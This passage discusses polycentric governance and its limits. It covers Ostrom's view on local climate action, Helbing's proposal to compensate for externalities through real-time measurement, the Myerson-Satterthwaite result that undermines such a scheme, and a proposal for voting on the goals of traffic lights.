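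Ostrom later applied polycentric governance to climate change. She argued that cities, firms and national governments should not wait for a global treaty, since cutting emissions can also bring local benefits such as cleaner air. She acknowledged that polluting firms might move elsewhere, policies might conflict, and some people would still leave the effort to others. Polycentric governance lets people compare different rules and keeps many mistakes local, but the combined local efforts may still be too small. It is also too slow to set up during a blackout, so grid operators have to agree beforehand who will act.

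### Helbing's later proposals

Helbing moved closer to this position in 2015. Besides weakly linked modules, he recommended giving local decision-makers more freedom, along with the education and information they would need. He also acknowledged that diversity makes it harder for the parts to work together.

Helbing proposes to resolve conflicts of interest by measuring the harm and benefit people cause each other, and making them pay or receive compensation. Suppose a factory gains €100,000 by polluting a river and the fishers downstream lose €60,000. If the factory pays them €80,000, both sides end up €20,000 better off. If the fishers lose €150,000 instead, the pollution should stop. Helbing wants the Planetary Nervous System to measure these effects in real time. He also wants a separate kind of value for each effect, because he thinks money alone cannot steer an economy, just as a body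 cannot stay healthy on water alone.

Sensors can measure pollution but not what clean water is worth to the fishers, who have a reason to exaggerate its value. Roger Myerson and Mark Satterthwaite proved in 1983 that when a buyer and a seller each keep their valuation private, and either might value the item more, no voluntary rule without outside money can ensure that every worthwhile trade takes place. Helbing's system would therefore need either subsidies or an authority that can force people to take part.

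Marcin Korecki, Helbing and colleagues (2024) offered a more practical answer to the question of who chooses the goals. They proposed letting road users vote between several ways of running traffic lights, each designed for a different goal. This could work at a junction, where the people affected are easy to identify and soon see the results. It would be much harder for the fertiliser trade, where those affected include farmers and consumers in countries that have no say over another government's exports.
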